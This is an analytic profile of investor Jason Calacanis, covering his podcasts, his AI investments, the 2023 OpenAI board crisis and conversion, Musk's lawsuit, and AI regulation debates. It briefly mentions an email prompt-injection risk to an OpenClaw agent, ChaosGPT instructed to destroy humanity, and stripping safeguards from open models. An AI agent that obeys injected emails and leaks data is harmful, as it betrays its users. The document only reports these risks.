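# Jason Calacanis on AI regulation, open source and OpenAI governance

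## Who Jason Calacanis is and what he has at stake in AI

Jason Calacanis (born 1970) is an American podcaster and angel investor, meaning that he buys shares in companies so young that they may not yet have a product. He hosts *All-In*, a weekly show on business, technology and politics, with fellow investors Chamath Palihapitiya, David Sacks and David Friedberg. He also hosts *This Week in Startups*, which he founded in 2009. He has an audience of founders and investors, a fund that backs some of those founders, and a co-host who went to work on AI policy in the White House, though he does not train AI models or write rules for them himself.

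### From a trade magazine to angel investing

Calacanis started out as a reporter covering New York's internet companies. In 1996 he launched *Silicon Alley Reporter*, a 16-page photocopied newsletter that grew into a 300-page magazine during the dot-com boom. In 2003 he and Brian Alvey founded Weblogs, Inc., a network of blogs, and AOL agreed to buy it two years later for $25–30 million.

His next company, Mahalo, has the most bearing on AI. It opened in 2007 as a search site whose human editors compiled the kind of results pages that Google produced by algorithm. It relied on Google for visitors and advertising. In 2011 Google changed its ranking formula in an update named Panda, and the software firm Sistrix measured a fall of more than 75 percent in the traffic Google sent to Mahalo. Calacanis said in 2014 that the site had once earned $10 million a year from advertising, that he had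 to lay off 80 people, and that he wanted "revenge". Matt Cutts, who led Google's work against spam, had dismissed the site in 2007 as spam with no original content. Calacanis therefore knows both sides of the dispute that publishers now have with AI companies, because Mahalo was a publisher that depended on Google and also a business built largely on links to other people's pages.

By then he had turned to investing. According to LAUNCH, the investment firm he runs, he was the first "scout" for the venture capital firm Sequoia and led its investments in Uber and the trading app Robinhood in that role. A scout finds very young companies and invests small sums in them for a larger firm. His $25,000 investment in Uber was worth roughly $100 million by 2017, the year he published *Angel*, a guide to investing in startups.

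That is a return of about 4,000 to one, and it helps explain his habits of mind. An angel investor can lose only the money he put in, while one investment like Uber can cover thousands of failures. Someone who has made a fortune this way has learned to say yes early and to see caution as the more expensive mistake. That lesson applies poorly to a technology whose failures might harm people who never agreed to the risk, and much of the argument over AI safety is about whether AI is such a technology.

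### How the shows feed the fund

Calacanis runs his podcasts and his investment firm, LAUNCH, almost as one business. In the memo for its fourth fund, which aimed to raise $100 million and back more than 400 startups, LAUNCH told investors that *All-In* and *This Week in Startups* "drive thousands of startups to apply" for its money. It said that founders name the podcasts more often than anything else when asked how they heard of the firm, and that more than 15,000 founders contact it each year, of whom 3,000 get a first call. LAUNCH was raising money and had good reason to exaggerate these figures, but it is easy to check that Calacanis uses the podcasts to attract startups, because he does it on air.

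On 11 February 2026 Calacanis devoted an episode to OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model carry out tasks in a person's email, files and other accounts. All three guests on This Week in Startups' *How These 3 Founders are building on Open Claw* (2026) had built something on it. Presh Dineshkumar, a former LAUNCH employee, showed how his agent answered emails and traced a bug in one of his apps, and mentioned in passing that LAUNCH was vetting his company for a new round of funding. Vishnu, an engineer, rented out ready-made copies of OpenClaw from $3.99 a month and had about 71 users. Calacanis told him that such hosting looked like a commodity, then a minute or two later offered him $25,000 or $125,000, with a monthly slot on the show to report his progress. Vishnu took the larger sum for 7 percent of the company, which values it at about $1.8 million. Calacanis made offers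 to two guests that day and told the audience he had "just spent 250k."

The next episode, E2249, came out the same week, titled "Why J-Cal Invested to 200K in a former Employee". Dineshkumar, the former employee, returned to pitch the startup in which Calacanis had invested $200,000.

He discloses these interests. He told viewers that LAUNCH had incubated Dineshkumar's company, and while reading an ad for the payroll firm Deel, he said he owned shares in it. He also talks about the technology's risks. He pressed Dineshkumar on whether a stranger could email the agent and trick it into giving away company data, and he warned against running OpenClaw on a computer that holds passwords and bank accounts. If there is a bias, it comes from the choice of guests, since founders with working demos, unlike critics of the technology, are potential investments for LAUNCH.

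*This Week in AI*, his newer podcast, has an even narrower range of guests. Calacanis describes its format in *This Week in AI* as "Jason + 3 CEO-level experts". For the first episode he hosted, "What is Holding OpenClaw Back?!", on 18 February 2026, the experts were the heads of three AI companies. The podcast does cover risk. My Podcast Data's *This Week in AI* lists an episode from two weeks earlier in which the producer, Oliver Korzen, interviewed two security specialists about holes in OpenClaw, and an episode in March discussed why Americans distrust AI. Pod Engine's *This Week in AI* listing shows that in September 2026 Calacanis interviewed three guests about the dangers of agents that work together. These are mostly risks that a company faces when it ships a product. People who run such companies know these risks well, but they are less detached about whether society should allow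 the product at all.

Calacanis turned to AI early in the boom. In June 2023 he posted that people working in crypto should move to AI, and in July LAUNCH published a note on its investment in the startup Podcast AI. The firm now offers young companies $25,000 or $125,000 through its training programmes, including one in Riyadh with the Saudi investor Sanabil.

In the OpenClaw episode, Calacanis estimated that an app company used to need about ten people and at least $1 million a year, but that three or four people might be enough with AI agents. If he is right, each of his $125,000 cheques covers a far larger share of a startup's costs than it used to. Startups at this stage rent or download their models, so he gains when models are cheap and plentiful, and he would lose from rules that impose a fixed cost on every developer, however small. He also stands to gain from automation. In June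 2026 he told Tim Miller, host of the Bulwark Podcast, in *The Real Reason Silicon Valley Won't Criticize Trump* (2026), that for ten years he had "invested in and been pitched on" companies that promise to replace workers such as restaurant cashiers. In the same conversation he predicted that many blue-collar and middle-management jobs would go, a message unlikely to promote his investments.

### Musk, Altman and Sacks

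Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival to it, invested in Mahalo, which shut down in 2014. More recently, Calacanis and Sacks helped with the transition when Musk bought Twitter in 2022. Their involvement shows that Musk trusted Calacanis at a delicate moment. It also gives Calacanis a reason to see Musk's disputes from Musk's side, though it doesn't prove that he does.

Calacanis has a sour history with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman was president of Y Combinator, the best-known startup accelerator (a short programme that gives young companies cash and coaching in return for shares), when it barred Calacanis from its 2016 Demo Day, where its startups present to investors. Altman wrote on the forum Hacker News that the ban was due to founders' complaints about their dealings with Calacanis. The two had already clashed that January, when Calacanis disputed a claim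 Altman had made about accelerators, according to Mattermark (2016). They were also competitors. LAUNCH runs its own accelerator, and its fund memo describes how it asked founders rejected by Y Combinator to send their applications to LAUNCH instead.

Calacanis had a grievance against Altman years before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. This is a reason to check his claims about OpenAI, but it doesn't affect whether they are true. He has been just as harsh about other founders. In 2018 he called Mark Zuckerberg "completely immoral" in how he ran Facebook, and announced that he had sold all his shares in the company.

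Calacanis's statements on OpenAI are also hard to interpret because his tie to Musk and his quarrel with Altman both give him reason to criticise Altman. An attack on Altman could come from loyalty, resentment or an honest reading of the facts, and readers cannot tell which from the attack alone. A defence of Altman or a criticism of Musk is better evidence of independent judgement.

Sacks was a limited partner in the first fund Calacanis raised, so he supplied money and left the choice of companies to Calacanis. His share must have been modest by either man's standards, since the whole fund was $10 million. Their shared show ties them more closely, because each gains when the other draws listeners and an open break would hurt both. Even so, they have not always agreed. Miller, whose publication is hostile to Donald Trump, called Calacanis the most "middle of the road" of the four and said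 he had sounded more worried about job losses than some of his co-hosts. In the same interview Calacanis said, without naming Sacks, that some people in technology deny those losses to protect Trump.

### The co-hosts and the White House

Palihapitiya was an early executive at Facebook and founded the investment firm Social Capital. Friedberg founded the Climate Corporation, a farm-data company that Monsanto bought in 2013, and has since invested in and run companies in food and agriculture. Sacks was an early executive at PayPal and founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures in 2017.

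Sacks is the one with power over AI policy. He held a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home in 2024, and on 5 December Trump named him "White House A.I. & Crypto Czar" in *Statement by President-elect Donald J. Trump* (2024). He was a special government employee, a temporary status limited to 130 working days within a year, according to Crowdfund Insider's *David Sacks Transitions from White House Crypto and AI Czar to Co-Chair* (2026). On 26 March 2026 he said that he had used up his days and would become co-chair of the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, according to Newser's *White House AI, Crypto Czar Says His Time Is Up* (2026). A White House adviser had told Fox Business that Sacks would also keep the czar's duties, but Sacks's own account rules that out.

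Sacks gave up the title of AI czar but stayed involved in AI policy. In September 2026, CBS News still introduced him as the "top Trump adviser on AI" in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Duster (2026) reported in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* that Trump gave the title to Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in October. A month later, Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, still called Sacks a Trump AI adviser. Hashim also found that two of the three directors of the Innovation Council, which campaigns for lighter AI rules, were senior executives at Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures. Sacks also stayed on the All-In Podcast, which still listed all four men as hosts in October 2026.

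The show's ties to the government were closest on 23 July 2025, when the administration published its AI Action Plan. Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, had spent six months producing the 28-page document. Its more than 90 recommendations included looser federal and state rules on AI, more data centres, and checks that the language models the government uses are free of ideological bias. *All-In* and Hill and Valley, a coalition of legislators and technology investors, hosted the launch in Washington as a live podcast called "Winning the AI Race". Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan*, describes Sacks sharing the stage with his co-hosts and interviewing guests including Vice President JD Vance and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Vance told the crowd that America would have its own leaders to blame "if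 we regulate ourselves to death", and Friedberg said that AI was "not destroying jobs".

Goldman doesn't quote Calacanis, and the event isn't evidence that he agreed with the plan. But *All-In* became a participant in the debate by helping to launch the plan, which one of its hosts co-wrote, and its later discussions of AI regulation should be read with that in mind.

### Open models, regulatory capture and public benefit corporations

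A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The developer of an open model publishes this file. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model in private, retrain it for another purpose or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers and sells access, so it can watch for misuse, cut off customers and raise the price. People often call any downloadable model "open source", even when its developer withholds the training data and the code. They also confuse models with the software that uses them. OpenClaw, for example, is open-source software that relies on a separate model, and one guest on the February episode had paired it with Google's Gemini, which is closed.

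Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. The economist George Stigler set out the classic version of the idea in 1971. Suppose a government required every developer to pass $10 million worth of safety tests. A company like OpenAI could easily pay for them, but a startup living on $125,000 from LAUNCH would close. A large company might therefore support the rule for reasons that have little to do with safety. Its support does not prove capture, because the rule might also protect the public. A better test is whether the rule burdens smaller rivals more than safety requires. Companies can also capture regulation by getting rules removed, so an investor who advises a government to loosen them is open to the same suspicion as a laboratory that asks for licensing rules.

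A public benefit corporation may make profits for its shareholders, but its directors must also weigh a public mission written into its charter. A nonprofit, by contrast, has no shareholders. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and now runs its business through a public benefit corporation. Its rival Anthropic is also one. The directors' duty to the mission is hard to enforce. Under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies register, only shareholders with a substantial stake, and not the public the mission is supposed to serve, can sue directors for neglecting it.

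## OpenAI: the 2023 board crisis, the for-profit conversion and Musk's lawsuit

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled its business, a "capped-profit" company that the nonprofit had set up in 2019. Investors could earn only a fixed multiple of their money (100 times for the earliest), and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The directors' duty was to the mission of creating safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal*, Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023) contrast this with the usual doctrine that a board works for its shareholders. Microsoft had promised $10 billion but had no vote on the board. Altman held no shares, so he lacked the voting power that protects a founder like Zuckerberg.

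The founders had chosen this arrangement deliberately. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, in 2015 they considered a government project but thought it unworkable, and they rejected a venture-backed startup because they did not want one profit-seeking company to control a superintelligence. By 2019 the nonprofit needed more money than donors would give, so it took on investors but kept its board in charge.

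Three of the six directors in November 2023 worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three more directors had left earlier that year, and the board had not replaced them.

- Friday 17 November: the board fired Altman on a video call, saying he had been "not consistently candid" with it. It also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned within hours.
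- Saturday 18 November: at Altman's house, he and his allies designed a backup company called Phoenix, as Brockman later told the podcast of Farnam Street.
- Sunday 19 November: talks about Altman's return broke down. The board appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive, and Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a research division of their own.
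- Monday 20 November: more than 95 percent of the staff had signed a letter threatening to quit unless both men came back. Sutskever apologised and took their side.
- Tuesday 21 November: OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Of the directors who had fired him, only D'Angelo stayed on.

### What Calacanis broadcast during the crisis

Soon after Brockman quit, Calacanis went live with the entrepreneur Sunny Madra for an emergency episode of This Week in Startups, "BREAKING: Sam Altman fired from OpenAI, chaos ensues!" According to the episode notes, they speculated about Altman's "extraordinary deal-making", his lack of OpenAI shares and the launch of Humane, a maker of wearable AI devices that he had backed. They called one segment "no conflict, no interest", after an old venture-capital quip that a deal without a conflict of interest isn't worth doing. So their first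 guess was that Altman's outside business had got him into trouble.

By Monday the board was being criticised too. Sacks joined Calacanis and Madra for This Week in Startups' *OpenAI Chaos Continues with Sunny Madra and David Sacks* (2023), which the show billed as covering "the board's failure", among other topics. The published summary, which does not attribute its points to any one of the three men, compares the firing with Apple's removal of Steve Jobs and with the scandal at Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company. It criticises the board for dismissing Altman abruptly without giving clear reasons, and warns that employees on work visas might be unable to leave. The show's notes also list a segment on startups that relied on OpenAI's models, in which the affair was called "a brutal momentum killer", and another on "why you shouldn't innovate on corporate structure".

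Ron Conway, a well-known angel investor, also compared Altman to Jobs on the evening of the firing, Lichtenberg and Ivanova report. The comparison conveys the shock, but it undermines the lesson about corporate structure. Apple in 1985 had the structure that Silicon Valley recommends, with shareholders and a conventional board, and that board still sided against Jobs. A standard structure would have saved Altman only if he had also held enough votes to be hard to remove, and OpenAI's founders had set up the nonprofit to avoid that kind of private control.

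The complaint about the board's silence has held up much better. The directors asked hundreds of employees to accept Altman's firing without telling them what he had done. Sutskever told staff that it was needed to make sure AGI benefited humanity. The chief operating officer then said the cause was "a breakdown in communication", not malfeasance or safety, and Shear also denied that the board had fired Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. Platformer, which took the board's worries seriously, concluded that these statements all but exonerated Altman.

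The staff's revolt is weaker evidence about who was right. Employees on visas did have reason to fear a collapse. But Microsoft was offering jobs, and many of the staff were waiting to sell shares at a valuation of close to $90 billion, a sale the crisis had put in doubt. Their near-unanimous letter shows that they wanted Altman back, but not whether loyalty, fear or money mattered most. The prediction about momentum was wrong. Ten months later, All-In (2024) was debating whether OpenAI was worth $150 billion.

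Calacanis had an old quarrel with Altman and, to his credit, his show did not use the firing to settle it. But siding with Altman served his interests as an investor. A collapse at OpenAI would have hurt startups like his, and angel investors do badly when a board can put other goals ahead of share value.

### What came out about the board's reasons

The case for the board starts with its job of putting safe development ahead of money. When he was fired, Altman was also launching Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's eyeballs, and seeking billions for a company to make AI chips. Platformer saw an obvious conflict between a nonprofit meant to promote caution and a chief executive raising money to speed the technology up. An ordinary board might have welcomed the chip company, but OpenAI's had a duty to ask what Altman had told it and when.

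In December 2023, press reports gave more detail about Altman's alleged lack of candour. The New Yorker reported that he had approached directors one by one about replacing Toner, who had co-written a paper that seemed to criticise OpenAI. When the directors compared notes, some felt he had falsely portrayed other directors as supporting her removal. A person familiar with Altman's side said he admitted to being "ham-fisted" but denied trying to manipulate anyone. The Washington Post reported that senior OpenAI leaders had also complained to the board about how Altman treated employees. If these accounts are right, the directors believed Altman was about to change the membership of the board that supervised him, which would explain why they acted fast and without warning.

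In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The review attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and ruled out product safety concerns as the cause. Altman rejoined the board, and the full report stayed private. The directors therefore had better reasons than anyone could have known on 20 November, but they still managed the firing badly. Their legal power also gave them little control, because Altman, the staff and Microsoft could have rebuilt the company elsewhere within weeks. The episode's criticism of the structure missed that changing the corporate form would not have given any board control over employees who were ready to leave together.

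### An hour with Altman

Altman came on *All-In* on 10 May 2024, in the episode *In conversation with Sam Altman*. Calacanis opened by recalling that the two had been in Sequoia's first class of scouts. He mentioned that Altman had run Y Combinator, but not that Altman had barred him from its Demo Day. The mood was friendly. After the questions, Calacanis reminisced about a poker hand he had played against Altman, and the hosts invited Altman back to their game.

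In Swell AI's *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman*, which separates the speakers, Palihapitiya announced "the gossip part" and Calacanis asked what had happened in November, and whether somebody had stabbed Altman in the back or OpenAI had found AGI. Altman said he got a text the night before the board called him in his Las Vegas hotel room. He spent hours confused, then flew home thinking he would just go and do research. The next morning, he said, a couple of directors called about his return. Calacanis then asked where he had been when he heard the news.

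Sacks came closer to the cause by asking how far the nonprofit directors were responsible and whether they had clashed with people from the startup world. Altman said he strongly disagreed with what the directors had done but had "never once doubted their integrity" or their commitment to the mission. That was more generous than what Calacanis's own show had said about them. In the exchange about the firing, nobody asked Altman about the board's stated reason, that he had not been candid.

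Palihapitiya then asked why Altman had no equity, and Sacks asked why the board didn't give him a large grant. Altman explained that OpenAI needed a majority of directors with no financial interest in it, and said he wished he had taken shares so that he never had to answer the question. He said people found it "deeply unimaginable" that someone might not need more money.

Calacanis then listed Altman's projects, including Humane, Worldcoin's eyeball scanner, a reported $7 trillion plan for chip factories and a device with the former Apple designer Jony Ive. He suggested to Altman that the nonprofit directors had stopped trusting him because they could not tell which opportunities belonged to OpenAI and which to him, a theory from the emergency episode. Altman replied that OpenAI would get the equity in any device or chip company, which Calacanis said was not the public's perception. Altman's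 reply did not address whether the board had trusted him, and Calacanis moved on to ask where the $7 trillion figure came from.

The OpenAI Startup Fund would have been a better example of the confusion Calacanis was describing, because it was a documented case, while the chip plan existed mostly in press reports. Earlier that year it had emerged that Altman legally owned the venture fund, which carried the company's name. OpenAI described this as a temporary arrangement made for convenience, and had transferred control by the time of the interview.

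The hosts took different positions on regulation. Altman wanted an international agency to test the most powerful models, much as inspectors monitor nuclear weapons. Calacanis raised the charge of regulatory capture, that OpenAI could afford to lobby politicians for rules that startups could not afford to follow. Altman said he would accept a rule covering only models trained on computers that cost more than $10 billion, or even $100 billion. Calacanis called the nuclear comparison interesting but did not pursue it. He could have asked who would keep the threshold that high, or pointed out that it would probably have exempted every model then on sale, including OpenAI's.

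Calacanis had asked whether the rules would favour OpenAI over smaller companies. Friedberg questioned whether the government should have the power to inspect any company's code and model weights before release. He feared that officials would gain this power and that it would lead to something like a new dark age. Altman agreed with him about code and weights but defended tests of what a model does, comparing them to aircraft certification. Palihapitiya asked whether separate protective software, like the kind Meta released alongside its Llama models, might be enough.

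As soon as Altman had left, Calacanis announced as "breaking news" that all the projects he had listed were part of OpenAI. Altman had said this only about devices and chips, and the list included Humane and Worldcoin, which were separate companies. Sacks thought there had clearly been "some sort of culture clash" on the board, but said they didn't really know more than that. Palihapitiya expected OpenAI to be one of the four companies that mattered. He thought the models would all be about equally good and that most of the money would come from products built around them.

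One of the hosts then explained that guests never see the questions in advance, and that they had skipped Musk's lawsuit because Altman would have declined to comment. He probably would have, but that doesn't explain why they didn't pursue the question about trust, or why nobody raised the board's accusation. One of the hosts had asked about a grievance close to Musk's, that OpenAI had promised to be open and then closed its models, which a cynic might call a capitalist's move. Altman defended the change by pointing to the free version of ChatGPT, which gave people access to the technology without advertising.

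### From capped profit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI was by then planning to replace the capped-profit structure. On 27 September 2024 All-In gave about nine minutes to the implications of the conversion and twice as long to the $150 billion valuation. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's control but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It completed the conversion on 28 October, as The Information's *TITV Special Edition* (2025) reported. The business became a public benefit corporation without a cap on returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares and kept the right to appoint the company's directors.

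OpenAI defended the restructuring at an event on its own forum. Speakers said that a shortage of computing power was the biggest obstacle to better AI, that the new structure would make it easier to raise the vast sums required, and that the foundation could now start spending on curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. This is a serious argument about scale, and it explains why OpenAI needed investors, but it is little help in judging whether a quarter of the company was a fair price for what the charity gave up.

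Calacanis's advice in his November 2023 episode, to stick to the standard structure, suggests that he would approve of the conversion, while his ties to Musk suggest the opposite. The two positions are compatible, because a person may think that OpenAI should have been an ordinary company from the start and also that, having taken donations as a charity, it owed the charity full value when it converted. The advice that Sacks and Palihapitiya gave Altman in May 2024 is harder to reconcile with Musk's complaint. A large grant of shares would have settled Calacanis's worry about side deals by giving Altman every reason to keep his best ideas inside OpenAI. But it would also have made Altman rich from an organisation founded as a charity, which is close to what Musk was suing over.

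### The "bailout" episode

Ten days after the restructuring, *All-In* discussed whether private investors would be enough to fund OpenAI's data centres. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had suggested that the government might guarantee some of the borrowing for them. With a guarantee, taxpayers repay the lenders if the borrower cannot, so lenders accept a lower interest rate. She soon withdrew the suggestion, saying that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop. Sacks, then the White House AI czar, posted that there would be no federal bailout for AI.

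All-In's (2025) notes to its 7 November 2025 episode call Friar's remark a "faux pas" and list "trust issues" among OpenAI's problems. Brad Gerstner, a guest and OpenAI investor, raised the sharpest doubts. According to Shortform's *Does OpenAI Need a Bailout?* (2025), he asked how a company with $13 billion in revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion over five or six years. That is roughly 20 times its current revenue each year. Palihapitiya was more hopeful and expected OpenAI to end the year with annualized revenue of $20 billion.

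Shortform's summary does not attribute a position on the guarantee to Calacanis. It describes him arguing with Sacks about jobs, and joining Sacks and Gerstner in support of a national AI policy that would speed up infrastructure building. The summary is imperfect (it confuses Zohran Mamdani, who had just won New York's mayoral election, with Eric Adams), but it gives no reason to count him among the critics of a bailout. His support for federal help with infrastructure doesn't imply support for giving OpenAI public money, since that help can consist of quicker permits and more power stations.

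### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew the case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. He argued that he had given money to a charity founded to benefit humanity, and that Altman and Brockman had moved its valuable work into a business whose private owners had grown rich. He told the court that they "stole a charity", a phrase the reporter Gerrit De Vynck discussed on PBS (2026). He alleged breach of charitable trust, meaning that they had misused assets given for a particular purpose, and unjust enrichment. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. His donations came to $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), well short of the $100 million he had once said he gave.

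OpenAI replied that Musk had known about its plans all along. Mike Isaac of The New York Times described the company's version on PBS: around 2017, its leaders realised that training models might cost billions, more than a nonprofit could raise, instead of the tens of millions they had expected. Musk had wanted control of OpenAI and built a for-profit rival after failing to get it. Altman accused him of suing to hobble a competitor, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI could also point to its foundation, whose shares were worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, far more than all the donations it had ever received. Musk's side could answer that the size of the charity's stake doesn't prove it got a fair deal, because it had once controlled the whole enterprise and stood to receive everything above the investors' caps.

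The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026, according to the Associated Press (2026), and ended on 18 May without resolving any of these questions. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late on both claims. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed his claims. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jury never reached either the claim against Microsoft or OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire away its staff.

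Musk lost because of his own records. He testified that his suspicions grew in three phases, the last beginning around 2022, which was late enough to save the case. But his old tweets, emails and term sheets suggested that he had believed years earlier that OpenAI was abandoning its mission, according to The Ringer (2026). Evidence that the betrayal was obvious also made it harder for him to explain why he had waited to sue. After the verdict, he wrote that the only question was "WHEN they did it" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, The Free Press Journal (2026) reported. Musk would have to get the finding on timing overturned before any court considered whether the conversion was lawful.

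*All-In* had featured Musk's side prominently. Video Highlight lists an interview from late 2025 under the title "Elon Musk: OpenAI Betrayal". The notes for the episode four days after Musk lost (All-In, 2026) show no segment on the verdict, though the hosts spent 26 minutes on the share offering of his rocket company, SpaceX. On 2 June their guest was Friar, whose remark about a backstop they had discussed in detail in November. She talked about OpenAI's advertising business and when the company might sell its own shares to the public. Two years earlier, Altman had offered the lack of advertising as a sign of good faith.

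## Regulation, safety and open models: from the 2023 licensing proposal to Claude Fable 5

On 14 April 2023 the *All-In* hosts discussed AutoGPT, free software that made a language model write its own list of tasks and work through it with little human help. It had gained 45,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in two weeks and inspired ChaosGPT, a tongue-in-cheek version instructed to destroy humanity. Palihapitiya wanted a government body to vet AI models before companies sold them, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) vets medicines. According to Summify's *E124*, a machine-made summary of the episode, Sacks and Friedberg thought it was too early for such rules and feared they would hold back American companies while other countries advanced. The hosts also discussed a milder option, requiring cloud providers such as Amazon to run new agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment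 where they can do little damage. Summify does not attribute a position to Calacanis.

A month later Altman asked the US Senate for a new agency that would license the most capable models. All-In (2023) gave about 37 minutes of its 19 May episode to the hearing and the questions it raised, under the heading "Sam Altman playing chess with regulators". Sacks called the proposal regulatory capture. Calacanis gave the first clear sign of his own thinking a year later, when he asked Altman in person about the same charge. By May 2025 he was making the accusation himself.

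### How licensing could favour closed models

The fixed cost of a licence would fall hardest on cheap models. One such model, MPT-7B, came up in the May 2023 episode. The startup MosaicML had trained this open model in under ten days for about $200,000. A licence costing $2 million would have made it eleven times as expensive.

Licensing is also hard to apply to open models, because a regulator needs a licence holder who can answer questions, fix faults and lose the licence for breaking the rules. OpenAI can do this. MosaicML could have applied for a licence before publishing, but it could not have answered for the copies that other people retrained. Summify's *E129* compares overseeing open models to auditing every upgrade of Linux, the free operating system. A regulator could forbid publication or hold the original developer responsible for whatever strangers do with the model. Few developers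 would publish under either rule, and the closed labs would lose their cheapest competitors.

This reasoning is sound for a licence that every developer must hold, but much weaker for a rule that applies only above a high threshold. Altman told the senators that new laws should not slow down small companies, researchers or open-source projects. The remaining worry is that officials might lower the threshold later, which legislators could guard against by writing it into law.

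Regulatory capture can also occur where the danger is real. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers because the bans brought them business. We can't judge whether the Baptists were right about drink from the bootleggers' profits. Developers can't recall an open model once they release it, which makes open models hard to license but is also a reason for caution. If researchers find that an open model helps people design a virus, its developer can only publish a safer version and hope that people who would misuse the original switch to it.

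Altman's later conduct doesn't fit a simple story of regulatory capture either. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for America's lead. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been responding to a change of mind in Washington. But if he had planned to use licences to shut out rivals, he would have had little reason to disown them.

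### "Doomers" and the risk of extinction

At the end of May 2025, Calacanis opened the All-In episode *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside* by describing "AI doomerism" as the outlook of people concerned, "rightfully so", about AI's effects. He was responding to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had forecast mass job losses. Calacanis then suggested that a group with "a different agenda" was taking these worries further, and invited Sacks to explain.

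Sacks thought the agenda was global control over computing power. Calacanis had brought up an article on an "AI existential risk industrial complex", which mapped many organisations backed by about $1.6 billion. Much of the money came from effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Sacks pointed out that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had funded a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy, and that Holden Karnofsky, who had directed its grants, was married to Amodei's sister, herself a co-founder of Anthropic. He also noted that two officials who had worked on AI under President Biden had since joined the company.

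Calacanis interrupted to say that the other side would cite fears of job losses in the short term and, later, of a superintelligence that might kill humanity. He called the second fear "science fiction" but noted that Musk had voiced it too. He objected that they had turned a "nonzero chance" into a near certainty. Sacks accepted that the risk was real and said he thought about it all the time. He guessed that China had perhaps a 30 percent chance of winning the AI race and thought the existential risk was much lower. He most feared a government that used AI to control its citizens.

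Calacanis then argued that all his co-hosts could be right at once. He said some of the people sounding the alarm were "useful idiots" or had "god complexes", and thought they knew how the world should run. In his account, companies that wanted to be among the last three winners were using them, and so were people with a political programme. This is Yandle's alliance again, with the people sounding the alarm as the Baptists. Calacanis allowed that the effective altruists might be "the smartest kids in the room", but called them delusional.

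The evidence for all this was thin. Shared funding and family ties can explain why a group of organisations makes similar arguments, but they have no bearing on whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. By the same standard, listeners would have to dismiss *All-In* on AI policy, since one of its hosts was then running that policy for the White House. Palihapitiya said that Anthropic's safety warnings tended to coincide with its fundraising. But the company had closed a large round two months before Amodei's forecast, and it raises money so often that almost any statement would fall near a round. Sacks also left out Anthropic's policy staff with Republican ties. The word "doomer" was also confusing because it covered both people who expected unemployment and people who feared extinction. Someone can believe either without the other, and retraining programmes would do nothing to prevent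 extinction.

Calacanis conceded that the chance of extinction is above zero, but he gave that concession too little weight. His bet on Uber had a small chance of an enormous gain, while extinction is a small chance of an enormous loss. The useful questions are how small that chance is and what would have to be given up to reduce it. Sacks at least tried to answer the first, and he argued that strict rules could lose America its lead over China, while Calacanis mostly discussed the motives of the people asking.

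He also agreed with Sacks that the government should not act on job losses before they happened. "We don't need to be precogs", he said, a reference to the psychics in the film *Minority Report* who foresee murders. A year later, he made a good case for acting early.

### State laws and a national rule

The same episode spent 24 minutes on Trump's budget, the "Big Beautiful Bill", which contained a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The hosts did not mention this clause when discussing the bill, even though the episode's list of links included a Semafor article on Anthropic's lobbying against the bill. Listeners therefore heard a White House official's long account of Anthropic's hidden motives without learning that the company and the White House were in an ongoing dispute. The Senate removed the clause in July by 99 votes to 1.

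Calacanis returned to the subject in October 2025 as host of the All-In episode *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models ... State AI Regulation Frenzy*. California's governor had just signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In the "bailout" episode a month later, Calacanis supported a national AI policy.

An investor in very small companies has a fair reason to want a single national rule, since fifty different state laws could mean fifty sets of legal fees. But SB 53 is a poor example of the problem. It applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, far beyond the budget of anything LAUNCH funds, and its heaviest duties fall on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. The effect of preemption also depends on what replaces the state laws. A federal safety standard would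 give companies one rule to follow, but the 2025 clause would have suspended the state laws without replacing them with one.

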